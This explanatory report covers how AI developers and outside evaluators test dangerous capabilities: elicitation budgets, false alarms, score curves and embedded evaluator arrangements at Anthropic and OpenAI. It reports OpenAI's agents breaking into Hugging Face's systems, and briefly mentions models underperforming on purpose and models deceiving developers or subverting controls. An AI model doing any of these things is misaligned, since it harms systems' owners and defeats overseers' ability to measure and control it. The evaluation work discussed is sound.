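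Under the same policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report on a model that could automate AI research omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead. They get a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly, but they don't have to rerun any tests.

OpenAI tests its models under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and also has outside teams test them using their own methods, which it calls open-ended testing. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered risks including hacking and the planning of laboratory work. Outside testers may still depend on the company for information about elicitation. METR, for example, based its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected capabilities and how OpenAI had elicited them.

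### Reasons to limit the search

Evaluators also have good reasons to limit elicitation, one of which is to keep results comparable, as on commercial benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that they could apply to every model, and they recommend comparing generations at matched budgets. Even then, the choice of harness can favour one model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

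Cost is another reason. Each additional 5 points for Cedar's model requires doubling the budget. AISI notes that individual runs are cheap, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that can reduce this cost by ending testing where estimates are already precise or stable and continuing it where they are uncertain.

An open-ended search can also produce a false alarm. Suppose Cedar's model has a true success rate of 25% under every reasonable set-up, and an evaluator tries 27 of them on the 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is about 4.3 points, so by the best-of-K formula the highest will average

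$$25 + 4.3 \times 2.00 \approx 34\%.$$

Luck alone would lead the evaluator to report that the model had crossed the 30% threshold. The error would be smaller if the results were correlated, as with variants of a model. Running the winning set-up again on new tasks would correct the mistake. McFadyen and colleagues took a simpler precaution when they examined which tasks each model could solve. They counted a task only if the model had solved it in at least two separate runs.

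Evaluators also need to decide when to stop. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. Testing is most economical at the lowest point, but that point doesn't measure how much harm a model could do, because a government or a rich criminal group might pay several times the minimum. The European standard of matching the test to likely misusers is more relevant to risk, although someone still has to estimate what those misusers can afford.

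### Publishing a standard run and a best-effort run

An evaluator could publish two results, one from a standard run with fixed settings and one from a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, much as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

For Cedar, the two figures would be 10% and 33%, which would show that the budget mattered. For METR's test of Opus 4.5, they would be almost the same. The second run therefore shows whether a low standard score is due to the limit, and it is cheap at AISI's prices.

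The compromise works only if the safety threshold applies to the best-effort result. If it applies to the standard result, Cedar can publish 33% and still avoid the safeguards. But if the best-effort result triggers the safeguards, the developer has a reason to make a poor effort. Cedar could call 8 million tokens its best effort and report 20%.

One solution is to require the developer to continue until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rate of improvement at the end of a test as

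$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y(B)$ is the score with budget $B$. This gives the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in the budget, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. If Cedar stopped at 8 million tokens, $g$ would be about 17, so readers could see that the reported best effort was unfinished. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still above the cut-off at 50 million tokens. Even those results are lower limits on what the models can do.

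However, a cut-off of 1 is too sensitive for a small test. AISI's set has 71 tasks with five attempts each, or 355 runs per model. If one run succeeds in the second half of the budget, $g$ is about 0.94, which counts as weak growth, but a second success raises it to 1.87, and the model counts as still improving. A rule for deciding when to stop would need more runs or a less demanding cut-off.

A curve can also flatten before the model reaches its limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a poor harness or a limit on the number of turns can cause a plateau. A model may also underperform on purpose, which a larger budget would not correct. Publishing the whole curve and describing the methods would let others look for the first two problems. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to work out how large a budget must be to give an informative result. It is also developing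 ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The developer's incentive to put little effort into tuning would matter less if someone else did it. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

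Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

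| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert controls |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved employees, though Apollo may suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed models and periods, and some sensitive material within them |
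| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can request redactions |

METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The ban on architecture details exists because evaluators may also work for rival companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that if such details really matter, Anthropic will generally try to share them after an internal review. METR's embedded team also can't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

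Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are tighter. The team of six will stay for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold data for security reasons or to protect intellectual property.

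OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but critics say the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is more than outside testers usually get, but the critics are right that employees have much wider access.

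An outside check for under-elicitation depends mainly on whether the outsiders can choose the prompts, tools and budgets themselves. METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to allowing this, because within one large training run METR sets its own priorities and can design elicitation experiments. However, it is looking for misaligned behaviour there, not measuring skill at hacking or biology. OpenAI's other three assessors are likewise studying alignment, safeguards or the inner workings of models. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. That work directly concerns a dangerous capability, but SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

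The companies also choose their evaluators. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish. Transluce, which is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR has more freedom at Anthropic and has promised that its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, so readers should be able to see what it couldn't test.
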